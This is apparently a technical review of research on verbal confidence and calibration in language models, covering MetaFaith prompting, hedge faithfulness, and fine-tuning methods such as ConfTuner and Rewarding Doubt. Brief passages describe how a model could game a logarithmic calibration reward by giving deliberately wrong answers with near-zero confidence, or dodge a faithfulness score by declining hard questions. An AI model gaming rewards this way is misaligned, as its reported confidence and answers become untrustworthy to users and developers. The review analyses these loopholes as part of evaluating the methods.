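MetaFaith uses one model to write hedging instructions for another. A generator model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet) receives a master prompt that asks for ten system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's question. The master prompt contains one of three strategies:

- The model should reflect on its own certainty before it answers.
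- The model has high *metacognitive sensitivity*, a psychologists' term for how well someone's confidence tracks their performance, and should express its certainty accordingly.
- The model has this sensitivity and can draw on a list of 17 hedges with probabilities, from "almost no chance" (0.07) to "almost certain" (0.92).

The prompts in the second and third strategies simply describe the model as knowing how sure it is. The developer puts a generated prompt before the ordinary hedging instruction. The version with the list did best in early trials, so Liu and colleagues used it for their main results, which they averaged over 20 generated prompts.

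| Model (average cMFG, 10 datasets) | No instruction | "Precisely hedging" | Best instruction per dataset | MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
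| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

MetaFaith improved on the "precisely hedging" instruction for all 17 models in the full results, by 0.07 to 0.24. Its margin over the best instruction for each dataset was smaller, from 0.03 for GPT-5 to 0.14 for one version of Tulu 3. This second comparison is demanding because MetaFaith's prompt was not chosen separately for each dataset. For GPT-5, though, a one-sentence instruction to rely on its own perception provided most of the benefit, averaging 0.62 against MetaFaith's 0.67.

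The headline gain of up to 61% comes from Tulu 3 70B, which rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Its starting score was low partly because it got 0.14 and 0.13 on two sets of exam questions. If answers fill all ten confidence bands, cMFG cannot fall below about 0.2 however badly a model hedges, so some bands were probably empty for those two sets. Leaving both out reduces the gain to about 41%. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a similar problem, because more than half of its average gain comes from one dataset, where it scored exactly 0.00 under every plain instruction and 0.68 with MetaFaith.

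A more basic doubt is whether MetaFaith taught models to place their hedges well or mostly made them less emphatic about everything. All 17 models ended between 0.63 and 0.69, wherever they started. By the formula above, a model would score in the same range if it gave every answer a fixed decisiveness of about 0.75 to 0.85, roughly the strength of "very good chance". The averages therefore fit either explanation. A correlation between decisiveness and confidence across individual answers would help to tell them apart.

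An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the prompt at a time, gives a partial answer about which ingredient works. These are the averages on PopQA, where a range covers the two generator models:

| Prompt | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Precisely hedging" only | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| With the hedge list | 0.68–0.69 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.68–0.69 |
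| With the claim of sensitivity | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| With both | 0.75 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the appeal to self-awareness is crucial. It did slightly better than the list, but either one alone gave at least half of the full gain. The list also has an unfair advantage, because its probabilities come from the same kind of survey data as the examples that show the judge how to score. Both put "little chance" at 0.129 and "we doubt" at 0.224, so a model given the list can predict almost exactly how the judge will interpret its hedges. The appeal to self-awareness doesn't provide this information, so its results are better evidence that reflective prompts have an effect.

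Human raters also preferred MetaFaith. Three graduate students who work on language models compared 120 pairs of response sets. Each pair contained three responses to a question generated with the "precisely hedging" instruction alone and three generated with MetaFaith added. The students chose the set that conveyed the model's confidence more helpfully and reliably, ignoring whether the answers were correct. MetaFaith won 83% of the comparisons outright, and the raters agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). Three responses give a rater only a rough idea of how much a model's answers vary, so the result is stronger evidence that the hedges read well than that they were faithful. The comparison also used the "precisely hedging" instruction as its baseline, which was the weaker one.

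This kind of prompting needs no training, but Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* that it lowers accuracy and that training gives better results.

### Why better factual calibration can lower faithfulness

Liu and colleagues also tried methods designed to make a model's confidence better match its accuracy. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) estimates confidence from the probabilities of the words in a response, giving more weight to those that carry its meaning. Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) prompts a model to list relevant facts and reflect on them before it answers. Across four models and four datasets, cMFG was 0.39–0.62 without these methods. It fell to 0.10–0.21 with SAR and 0.17–0.28 with FaR.

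In a hypothetical case, a model writes that an answer is "probably" right, which a reader takes as 70%, and 70% of its repeated answers agree, giving it a faithfulness of 1. A factual method then lowers the confidence estimate to 0.2 because such answers are right only 20% of the time. The estimate becomes more accurate, but the sentence still says "probably", so faithfulness drops to 0.5. SAR has this effect because it lowers the estimate without changing the wording. FaR widens the gap between wording and estimate both by replacing the estimate and by adding explanations that make the responses sound more decisive.

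Much of the drop may therefore come from changing the measure of confidence. FaR estimates confidence as the probability a model assigns to the reply "True" when asked whether its answer is true. When Liu and colleagues used that estimate with the ordinary hedging instruction instead of FaR, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.07 on PopQA, compared with 0.59 when they used agreement among samples and 0.23 with FaR. Temperature scaling, which rescales the estimates with one fitted number, also leaves the wording unchanged, yet it raised cMFG in 11 of 16 cases. The experiment shows that fixing a confidence estimate does not fix the words in the answer, but it doesn't show that training a model to be factually calibrated would make its hedges less faithful.

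### The judge, the samples and the reader

The study depends on the judge's ratings of decisiveness. For 300 answers, each rewritten to contain a hedge, Liu and colleagues compared these ratings with the average probability that people assign to that hedge. The correlation was 0.67, and it was 0.68 on 800 longer texts that people had rated directly. These correlations are moderate, so the judge's rating of a single response is unreliable. But its average rating for each phrase was close to the human median (0.20 for "unlikely" in both cases), so its errors should partly cancel over a thousand questions.

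It still did far better than the 2024 scoring method. In Liu and colleagues' check, that method's scores correlated with human readings at only 0.21, and it rated "about even" at 0.81 and "almost no chance" at 0.91. The 2024 scores may therefore understate how much the models' hedges softened their answers, and they are not comparable with the later ones.

Even a perfect judge would reflect only an average reader's interpretation of a hedge, and readers disagree about what hedges mean. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) therefore suggests treating each hedge as a spread of probabilities instead of one number. It also compared hedges with the facts and found that most models were poorly calibrated under default prompts and improved only after explicit prompting or fine-tuning.

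Agreement among samples is an imperfect measure of a model's confidence, as one of Liu and colleagues' own examples shows. GPT-4o-Mini replied that the authorship of *The New Troy*, a book by Alexandre Dumas, was uncertain. All 20 further responses also expressed ignorance, so the method recorded an intrinsic confidence of 1.0. The judge rated the reply's decisiveness at only 0.35, so the method counted a consistent admission of ignorance as badly unfaithful. The score also excludes responses that give no answer, so a model can avoid a penalty by declining the questions it is least sure of. Across models, the share of such responses was about 1% without an instruction, about 7% with the "precisely hedging" instruction and about 2% with MetaFaith.

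A model might use hedges in its own way, such as writing "perhaps" when it is fairly sure, and a user who knew this could still learn something from them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. They measured a model's average intrinsic confidence when it used each hedge, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence in other sentences with the same hedge.

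The predictions were reasonably good on new questions from the same dataset but worse on other datasets. GPT-5's average error grew from 0.11 to 0.26, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.08 to 0.12. Most models' hedges seemed to rank in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from counting unhedged sentences as a separate category. Excluding those sentences lowered the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.86 to 0.39. For these models, the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording.

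## Fine-tuning on graded answers: from GPT-3 to ConfTuner

Supervised fine-tuning needs example answers with suitable confidences, but an answer key shows only whether an answer is right. If a model correctly names the Loire as the longest river in France, the key can't show whether it should have stated 60% or 95% confidence, because that depends on how often the model gets similar questions right.

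Researchers therefore train on substitutes for the true probability. In an invented example, a model gets 30% of two-digit multiplications right. Asked for 10 × 10, it answers 100 in all ten samples. Asked for 37 × 48, it answers 1,756 in six of ten samples, but the right answer is 1,776. Three common substitutes give these targets:

| Substitute | Target for "10 × 10 = 100" | Target for "37 × 48 = 1,756" |
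|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on this type of question | 30% | 30% |
| Agreement among samples | 100% | 60% |
| Right-or-wrong grade | 100% | 0% |

If the confidence target is the model's accuracy on a question type, every two-digit multiplication gets the same target, however hard it is. Agreement among sampled answers can distinguish easier multiplications from harder ones, but it would also give a target of 100% to an error that the model repeats every time. Grading a single answer gives a target that depends on that answer but can only be 0 or 100%. Grading dozens of samples for each question allows values in between, though it requires much more sampling and grading.

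Ordinary SFT on grades can also make a model's stated confidence too extreme. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a group of questions that it cannot tell apart, and it learns from examples that say "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones. SFT makes a model match the frequencies in its examples, so the model would assign a probability of 0.6 to writing "100%". That probability is well calibrated, but if the model always writes its most likely output, it will write "100%" every time. A developer can read the internal probability directly, or change the training loss so that the model learns to write "60%".

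### CalibratedMath

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, avoided the problem by using accuracy on each question type. They tested the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks divided into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. They believed theirs was the first model shown to state calibrated confidence in its own answers in words.

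For each sub-task involving addition or subtraction, the researchers collected GPT-3's answers to 100 questions and used the share of right answers as the target confidence for all 100. This produced about 10,000 examples. They stopped training after about 2,700 because the Brier score on the training questions had stopped improving, even though the model was still getting closer to its targets. The targets limited how good the score could get. If GPT-3 gets one of two similar questions right, both receive a target of 50%, so training penalizes a model that can tell which answer is right for giving that answer a higher confidence.

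The researchers then tested the model on two other kinds of question. "Multi-answer" questions have several right answers ("Name any prime number below 208") and were much easier for GPT-3. Its median accuracy on them was 65%, compared with 21% on the training set. "Multiply-divide" questions were somewhat harder than the training set. The calibration error below is like ECE, but with the same number of answers in each group.

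| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier score / calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to write a percentage | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.155 / 0.190 |
| Fine-tuned to write one of five labels | 0.290 / 0.240 | 0.127 / 0.106 |
| Fine-tuned, probability of "True" | 0.337 / 0.384 | 0.117 / 0.071 |
| Not fine-tuned, probability of the answer | 0.374 / 0.337 | 0.104 / 0.094 |
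| Same percentage for every answer | 0.341 / 0.311 | 0.153 / 0.085 |

The written percentage was clearly the best signal on Multi-answer, although it was too low because GPT-3 had learned to give percentages on harder questions. On Multiply-divide, the written percentage did no better than giving every answer the same percentage, and the original model's internal probabilities had the best Brier score.

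Lin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had only learned that long numbers are hard. They fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format, which scored 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide. GPT-3's written percentages beat this model clearly on Multi-answer but only narrowly on Multiply-divide. GPT-3 had therefore probably learned more than these surface signs of difficulty, but perhaps not much more on some questions.

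The range of the training targets also mattered. When the researchers trained on Multiply-divide instead, the Brier score on Multi-answer was 0.363. Few targets in that training set were above 50%, and the fine-tuned model seemed able to write only percentages it had seen in training.

The same paper compared fine-tuning with putting examples in the prompt. The researchers placed up to 50 addition and subtraction examples, with their percentages, before each test question. They drew a new random set each time because GPT-3 tended to copy the last example of a fixed set. Calibration began to improve at about 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to that of the fine-tuned model.

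This comparison somewhat favours the prompt. The prompted confidence was a weighted average of GPT-3's five most likely outputs, whereas the fine-tuned model's confidence was a single output. Averaging barely changed the fine-tuned model's Brier score on Multi-answer (from 0.220 to 0.215), but Lin and colleagues note that it matters more when there are few examples. Each percentage in the prompt also came from about 100 graded answers, so although a prompt could convey much of what fine-tuning taught, it still required the work of making the targets. All the tests scored GPT-3's original answers, so they do not show whether fine-tuning affected its accuracy.

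### A second copy of the model as the judge

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that prompting alone cannot produce good calibration. They trained on about 20,000 answers, graded right or wrong, from 16 question sets. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, both with the multiple-choice options and without them, when the model had to write its own answer.

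In their method, the original model answers the question, and a fine-tuned copy reads both and judges whether the answer is correct. The confidence is the probability that the copy assigns to "yes", not a number that it writes. Using this probability avoids the problem with ordinary SFT on grades. The method also cannot lower accuracy, because the original model still gives the answers. The wording of those answers doesn't change either, so readers learn the confidence only if the software displays it.

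The researchers compared this method with three that need no training:

- They put the same kind of yes-or-no question to the original model and read its internal probability.
- They asked the original model to write a probability, using a slightly changed version of Tian and colleagues' prompt.
- They sampled ten answers and measured how much of the probability went to answers with the same meaning.

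On questions without answer options, more accurate prompted models were not better calibrated. Their AUROC rose slightly with accuracy, but even the best prompted model scored far below the worst fine-tuned one. Among the methods without training, written probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the weaker forms of fine-tuning, but were poorly calibrated even after rescaling. Sampling could be well calibrated, but it was very poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

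These results are stronger evidence for training small models from 2023 and early 2024 than for the general claim in the title. The written-probability test used a single guess and counted any unreadable reply as 50%, which hurts models that follow instructions badly. The prompt also contained no graded examples, although Lin and colleagues had found these helpful.

A small classifier trained on the model's fixed internal activations beat the baselines on multiple-choice questions, but good results on written answers required fine-tuning the model itself. Kapoor and colleagues did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also penalized differences between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original's. This penalty lowered the average ECE over the six models from 0.299 to 0.108 but hardly changed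 AUROC (0.702 without it, 0.716 with it).

Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the baselines and worked almost as well as fine-tuning on 20,000. More data kept helping, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 answers.

The confidence estimates transferred well to new subjects. Results on social science were similar to those in other fields, even though the training data contained almost none of it. Copies trained on multiple-choice questions worked on written answers with only a small loss, and vice versa. On questions with no answer, the fine-tuned copies gave lower confidence than the untrained methods did.

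Transfer to programming was weaker. The training data contained no code, and the researchers tested three models on 62 easy programming problems.

| Model (share of problems solved) | ECE: untrained judge → fine-tuned judge | AUROC: untrained judge → fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (3.2%) | 0.410 → 0.464 | 0.569 → 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B (27.4%) | 0.702 → 0.214 | 0.662 → 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (21.0%) | 0.527 → 0.561 | 0.471 → 0.702 |

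AUROC improved for all three, but ECE improved for only one. The judges had learned to rank answers in an unfamiliar field but not to estimate how often models fail there. The sample is small, and Llama 2 solved just two problems, so its AUROC is especially uncertain.

Two further experiments suggest that the judges learned largely to estimate how hard a question is and how plausible an answer looks, rather than to report self-knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so the copy could learn only which questions tend to be answered wrongly. It did worse than the full method but about as well as the classifier on fixed activations. Another model can also make these estimates. When Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B both judged Llama 2's answers, Mistral was better at telling which were right.

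### How ConfTuner learns a probability from grades

In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used graded answers to train models to state their own confidence. They argue that using accuracy on a question type as the target for confidence treats all questions of that type as equivalent, and that agreement among samples is noisy and takes a lot of computation to collect. ConfTuner needs only one graded answer per question.

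After the model answers and reaches the place where it will write its confidence, ConfTuner reads the probability it assigns to each possible level, for example each whole number from 0 to 100. The loss adds up the squared error of every level, weighted by that probability:

Loss = Σ (probability of writing level c) × (y − c)²

c and y mean the same as in the Brier rule, so the loss is the average Brier penalty the model would incur if it sampled its confidence from its own probabilities.

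This can teach the model a probability that appears in no label. In a simplified case with three levels, suppose the model is right on 60% of a group of similar questions.

| Level | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

If the model starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for writing 30%, 60% and 90%, its average loss is 0.1 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.312. Each right answer pushes it towards 90% and each wrong answer pushes it towards 30%, with different strengths. Over 100 questions, 60 of them answered correctly, switching from 90% to 60% adds 0.15 to the penalty on each right answer (9 in total) and removes 0.45 from the penalty on each wrong one (18 in total). Switching from 60% to 30% would add 19.8 and remove only 10.8. The loss is therefore lowest,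 at 0.24, when the model always writes 60%, even though every answer was graded 0 or 1.

Li and colleagues prove that, for any true probability, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the nearest available confidence level. Ordinary SFT on grades would instead leave the model split between "0%" and "100%".

A short training run may not reach this minimum. The model also sees only one grade for each question, so it must recognize which questions resemble each other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model and the course of training.

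### ConfTuner against prompts and earlier training

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B. All training was on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require several steps of reasoning. The out-of-domain tests were GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA.

The baselines included a plain request for a percentage and a top-k prompt whose stated confidences were averaged over three runs. The researchers also retrained two methods from 2024 on the same models. SaySelf uses agreement among samples as its target. LACIE trains a model to prefer confident right answers and unconfident wrong ones, and uses a model to judge how confident a response is. Each cell shows the ECE on HotpotQA, followed by the average over the other four sets.

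| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a percentage | 0.48 / 0.23 | 0.63 / 0.31 | 0.68 / 0.38 |
| Top-k prompt, three runs | 0.43 / 0.24 | 0.59 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 0.37 |
| SaySelf | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.54 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.37 |
| LACIE | 0.30 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.32 |
| ConfTuner | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.42 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.21 |

ConfTuner had the lowest average ECE for every model, both in and out of domain. The earlier training methods helped on HotpotQA, but on other datasets they were mostly little better than the prompts. ConfTuner's gain was much smaller on Qwen, which remained badly overconfident on HotpotQA despite being trained with the proper scoring rule.

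Discrimination improved less than calibration. Compared with the plain prompt, average AUROC over the four out-of-domain sets rose from 0.57 to 0.66 for Llama, from 0.60 to 0.68 for Qwen and from 0.52 to 0.65 for Ministral. On HotpotQA, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74, while its ECE fell by more than 90%. Much of that fall must come from the model stating lower confidence in general. Rescaling the prompted percentages using the same 2,000 graded answers might have achieved a large part of the fall without training the model, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

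Li and colleagues also asked the original Llama whether its answer was true and read the internal probability of "True". Averaged over all five sets, this probability had an AUROC of 0.669, almost the same as ConfTuner's 0.674 and well above the prompted percentage's 0.592. Its ECE was far worse than ConfTuner's (0.343 against 0.108). The untrained model's internal probability already separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the trained model's written confidence, so for Llama the training mainly made the written number reflect this information and corrected its overall level. That is still useful to people who see only the text.

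Training changed accuracy too, even though the loss scores only the confidence, because the model uses the same weights to answer.

| Accuracy, plain prompt → ConfTuner | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.2% → 33.2% | 29.0% → 28.6% | 31.6% → 30.4% |
| GSM8K | 79.7% → 78.5% | 86.8% → 86.2% | 69.8% → 70.8% |
| TriviaQA | 74.4% → 72.0% | 55.6% → 55.2% | 62.7% → 60.3% |
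| StrategyQA | 71.1% → 66.8% | 70.8% → 67.6% | 67.7% → 62.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 37.3% → 37.0% | 41.5% → 42.8% | 37.8% → 43.2% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points for Llama and less than one point for the other two models, but all three lost between 3 and 6 points on StrategyQA. LACIE reduced Llama's accuracy far more, from 36.2% to 18.5% on HotpotQA and from 74.4% to 53.6% on TriviaQA.

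Training ConfTuner took four minutes on four GPUs with 2,000 graded answers, whereas training SaySelf took two hours and used 90,000 questions with 100 sampled responses each. Answering a test set took about one minute with ConfTuner and about ten with the three-run prompt.

The choice of training questions mattered more than their number. Llama trained on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA had a lower ECE on GSM8K (0.075 against 0.128) but a much higher one on HotpotQA (0.231 against 0.041). Its average ECE over the five datasets was 0.148, still well below the 0.277 with the plain prompt.

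Some of the improvement carried over to other ways of stating confidence. With a new prompt that required "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage, average AUROC was 0.65 for the trained Llama and 0.57 for the original. When Llama was prompted to express its uncertainty in its own words, and GPT-4o estimated the implied percentage, average ECE was 0.148 after training and 0.191 before. That difference is much smaller than the one for written percentages, partly because the untrained Llama was already better calibrated in words than in numbers.

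### Transfer between subjects and between questions about confidence

These tests changed the scale or the wording but always asked about one answer at a time. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, also asked models to compare two questions and pick the one they were more likely to answer correctly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions), GSM8K and TriviaQA.

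To set the target for each question, they sampled ten answers and counted how many matched the most common one. The target was the model's accuracy at that level of agreement. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. They then shifted each target by a random amount of up to 5 percentage points either way. This had no clear effect on calibration, but it led the model to write 81 different confidence values on TriviaQA instead of 12.

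GPT-4.1-mini models trained on raw agreement had ECEs between 0.23 and 0.40 on new questions from the same three sets. Models trained on converted targets had ECEs between 0.04 and 0.08, with almost the same AUROC. The conversion is needed because the model's samples agreed more often than they were right, so training on raw agreement taught it to state too much confidence.

Within the training subjects, the gains over a plain request for a number were very large:

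| GPT-4.1-mini, trained and tested on | ECE: before → after | AUROC: before → after | AUROC of ten-sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.79 |

After training, confidence in a single answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as agreement among ten answers had, though for Llama it was somewhat worse on all three sets.

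The starting ECEs exaggerate how poorly calibrated the model was. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed, which lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer from 54% to 31% on MMLU-Pro and from 84% to 56% on TriviaQA. A model that always sounds confident does especially badly on the questions that remained. The plain request was also the only prompt they tested, so the study doesn't show how much a better prompt would have helped.

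To test transfer, the researchers trained one version of each model on all three sets and gave it medical questions (MetaMedQA), legal questions (LegalBench) and TruthfulQA. They trained another version both to state numbers and to compare pairs of questions. Each cell shows ECE, then AUROC, for the stated number.

| Model and test set | Before training | Trained on numbers | Trained on numbers and pairs |
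|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, medical | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.18 / 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, legal | 0.33 / 0.58 | 0.20 / 0.63 | 0.15 / 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.18 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, medical | 0.27 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.71 | 0.05 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, legal | 0.34 / 0.60 | 0.08 / 0.64 | 0.03 / 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 0.08 / 0.66 | 0.18 / 0.67 | 0.18 / 0.63 |

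Both models improved on medical and legal questions but became worse calibrated on TruthfulQA. They answered about 80% of TruthfulQA correctly, a much higher share than on their training questions, so training may have made them too cautious there. GPT-3 had also become underconfident when tested on arithmetic easier than its training problems. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC still rose on TruthfulQA, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, even though it moved further from the model's actual accuracy.

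Training on one way of asking largely failed to improve the other. Models trained only to compare pairs of questions did not state better numbers, and models trained only to state numbers did not reliably choose better between two questions. After training only on numbers, GPT-4.1-mini became slightly worse at picking the question on which its samples agreed more. The results fit better with models learning to answer one kind of question about their confidence than with models gaining better access to one general sense of certainty, which should have improved both skills.

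Training on both tasks improved the stated numbers in most of the out-of-domain tests. It is unclear whether variety was the cause, since the joint training seems to have used more examples. Compared with training on pairs alone, joint training made GPT-4.1-mini better at comparing pairs on new subjects but made Llama slightly worse.

Accuracy mostly stayed level in this study, as one would expect when a model is trained on its own most common answers. Training on a single subject was riskier. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6% after training only on trivia.

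## Training only the stated confidence: Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train only a model's stated confidence, to avoid damaging its answers. The model first writes an answer, which becomes a fixed part of the input for a second step. In that step, the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the reward depends on that number and on whether the answer was right. Because the model isn't rewarded for correctness in itself, it has no direct incentive to change its answers.

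### The logarithmic reward

The reward is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed, so higher is better. With c as the stated confidence:

Reward = log c if the answer is right, log(1 − c) if it is wrong

The best possible reward is zero. The last two columns of this table give the average reward when 60% or 90% of similar answers are right.

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average at 60% accuracy | Average at 90% accuracy |
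|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 | −0.55 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 | −0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | −6.91 | −2.76 | −0.69 |

In both cases, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being correct. For a true chance p and stated confidence c, the average reward is p log c + (1 − p) log(1 − c), and its slope with respect to c is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c). The slope is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so the average peaks at c = p.

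The −6.91 in the table is the natural logarithm of 0.001. Bani-Harouni and colleagues replace probabilities below 0.001 with 0.001, and this clipping keeps the penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence finite. Their formula puts the limit at the wrong end for incorrect answers, but this is probably a misprint, because their explanation describes limits at both ends.

Stating certainty is risky even after clipping. Of the eleven confidence levels, a model should choose 10 over 9 only if more than about 97.8% of such answers are right. Under the Brier rule, the threshold would be 95%. A response in the wrong format earns −3, which is worse than the average reward for honest confidence at any level of accuracy.

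Holding the answer fixed during training also prevents one way of gaming the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies the logarithmic reward as open to gaming when a model's answers are trained too, because a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence scores close to the maximum.

Whereas ConfTuner's loss covers all confidence levels at once, reinforcement learning tries one level at a time, which probably gives a noisier signal.

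### Prompts and training on the same model

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and TriviaQA. An answer counted as right if its word-overlap score with an accepted answer was above 0.5. The first four methods in the table use only prompts and sampling, the next two use the untrained model's internal probabilities, and the rest involve training.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
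| Plain request for a number | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Reasoning first | 0.307 | 0.638 | 62.7% |
| Top-k, five guesses | 0.161 | 0.667 | 60.2% |
| Repeated sampling, ten reasoned answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.316 | 0.780 | 59.6% |
| Probability of "True" when asked about the answer | 0.369 | 0.592 | 59.3% |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.527 | 57.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.544 | 52.6% |
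| LACIE (figures from its own paper) | 0.12 | 0.72 | not given |
| Probe on internal activations | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Compared with simply asking the model for its confidence, Rewarding Doubt cut ECE by more than 90% and left accuracy unchanged. AUROC also rose, which matters more because lowering confidence across the board could have produced much of the drop in ECE. The untrained model mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or above, while the trained model used a wider range that included low scores.

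Better prompting also helped. The top-k prompt more than halved the ECE but lowered accuracy by three points. Repeated sampling achieved 86% of the AUROC gain from training. Its ECE was still five times the trained model's, but a developer could reduce it by rescaling the agreement scores with graded answers, which training also requires. For deciding which answers to trust, the main benefit of training over sampling is therefore that the model needs to answer only once.

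The reasoning prompt uses a confidence scale from 0 to 10 but describes values closer to 5 as meaning a lower chance of being wrong, perhaps because someone adapted it from a five-point scale. A model that followed this instruction would write 5 when it was sure, so the 0.307 result probably understates what a correct version could achieve. None of the prompts contained graded examples or sample reasoning, which had helped in earlier studies.

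As with ConfTuner, some of the improvement probably came from making the written number reflect information the model already had. Before training, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.586 for the written number.

### The weaker training baselines

The comparison with earlier training methods is much less informative. The numbers for LACIE come from *LACIE* (2024), which took its confidence scores from a second model, Mistral 7B. That model read each response with the answer blanked out, and its probability of accepting the answer was the confidence score. The test covered 1,000 questions, but the ECE excluded those that the tested model did not answer. It also gave every bin equal weight, however few answers the bin held. LACIE's 0.12 measures how a simulated listener reacts to the wording, so it is not comparable with the 0.023 for a written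 number.

PPO-M and PPO-C, from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), are meant to correct reward models' tendency to score confident responses higher during general chat training. The paper trained with 20,480 general prompts rather than trivia, so neither method gave the model a comparable chance to learn how often it gets trivia questions right. The paper also started from a version of Llama 3 8B not yet trained on human preferences, and the methods' low accuracy in the TriviaQA comparison may reflect a similar difference in starting point.

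PPO-C did better in the paper that introduced it. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, it lowered the ECE of short answers from 0.208 to 0.046, although AUROC stayed near 0.58.

The probe, a small network that reads the model's activations at layer 24, was a stronger competitor. Its ECE was slightly lower than Rewarding Doubt's, with overlapping confidence intervals, but it had a lower AUROC.

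### Results on medical and commonsense questions

Bani-Harouni and colleagues then tested the trivia-trained model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on CommonsenseQA. Both are multiple-choice, so the question format changed along with the subject.

| Test set and method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, plain request | 0.448 | 0.508 | 50.7% |
| MedQA, probe | 0.210 | 0.551 | 50.5% |
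| MedQA, Rewarding Doubt | 0.115 | 0.665 | 51.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, plain request | 0.282 | 0.543 | 68.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, probe | 0.482 | 0.537 | 71.1% |
| CommonsenseQA, Rewarding Doubt | 0.293 | 0.639 | 71.6% |

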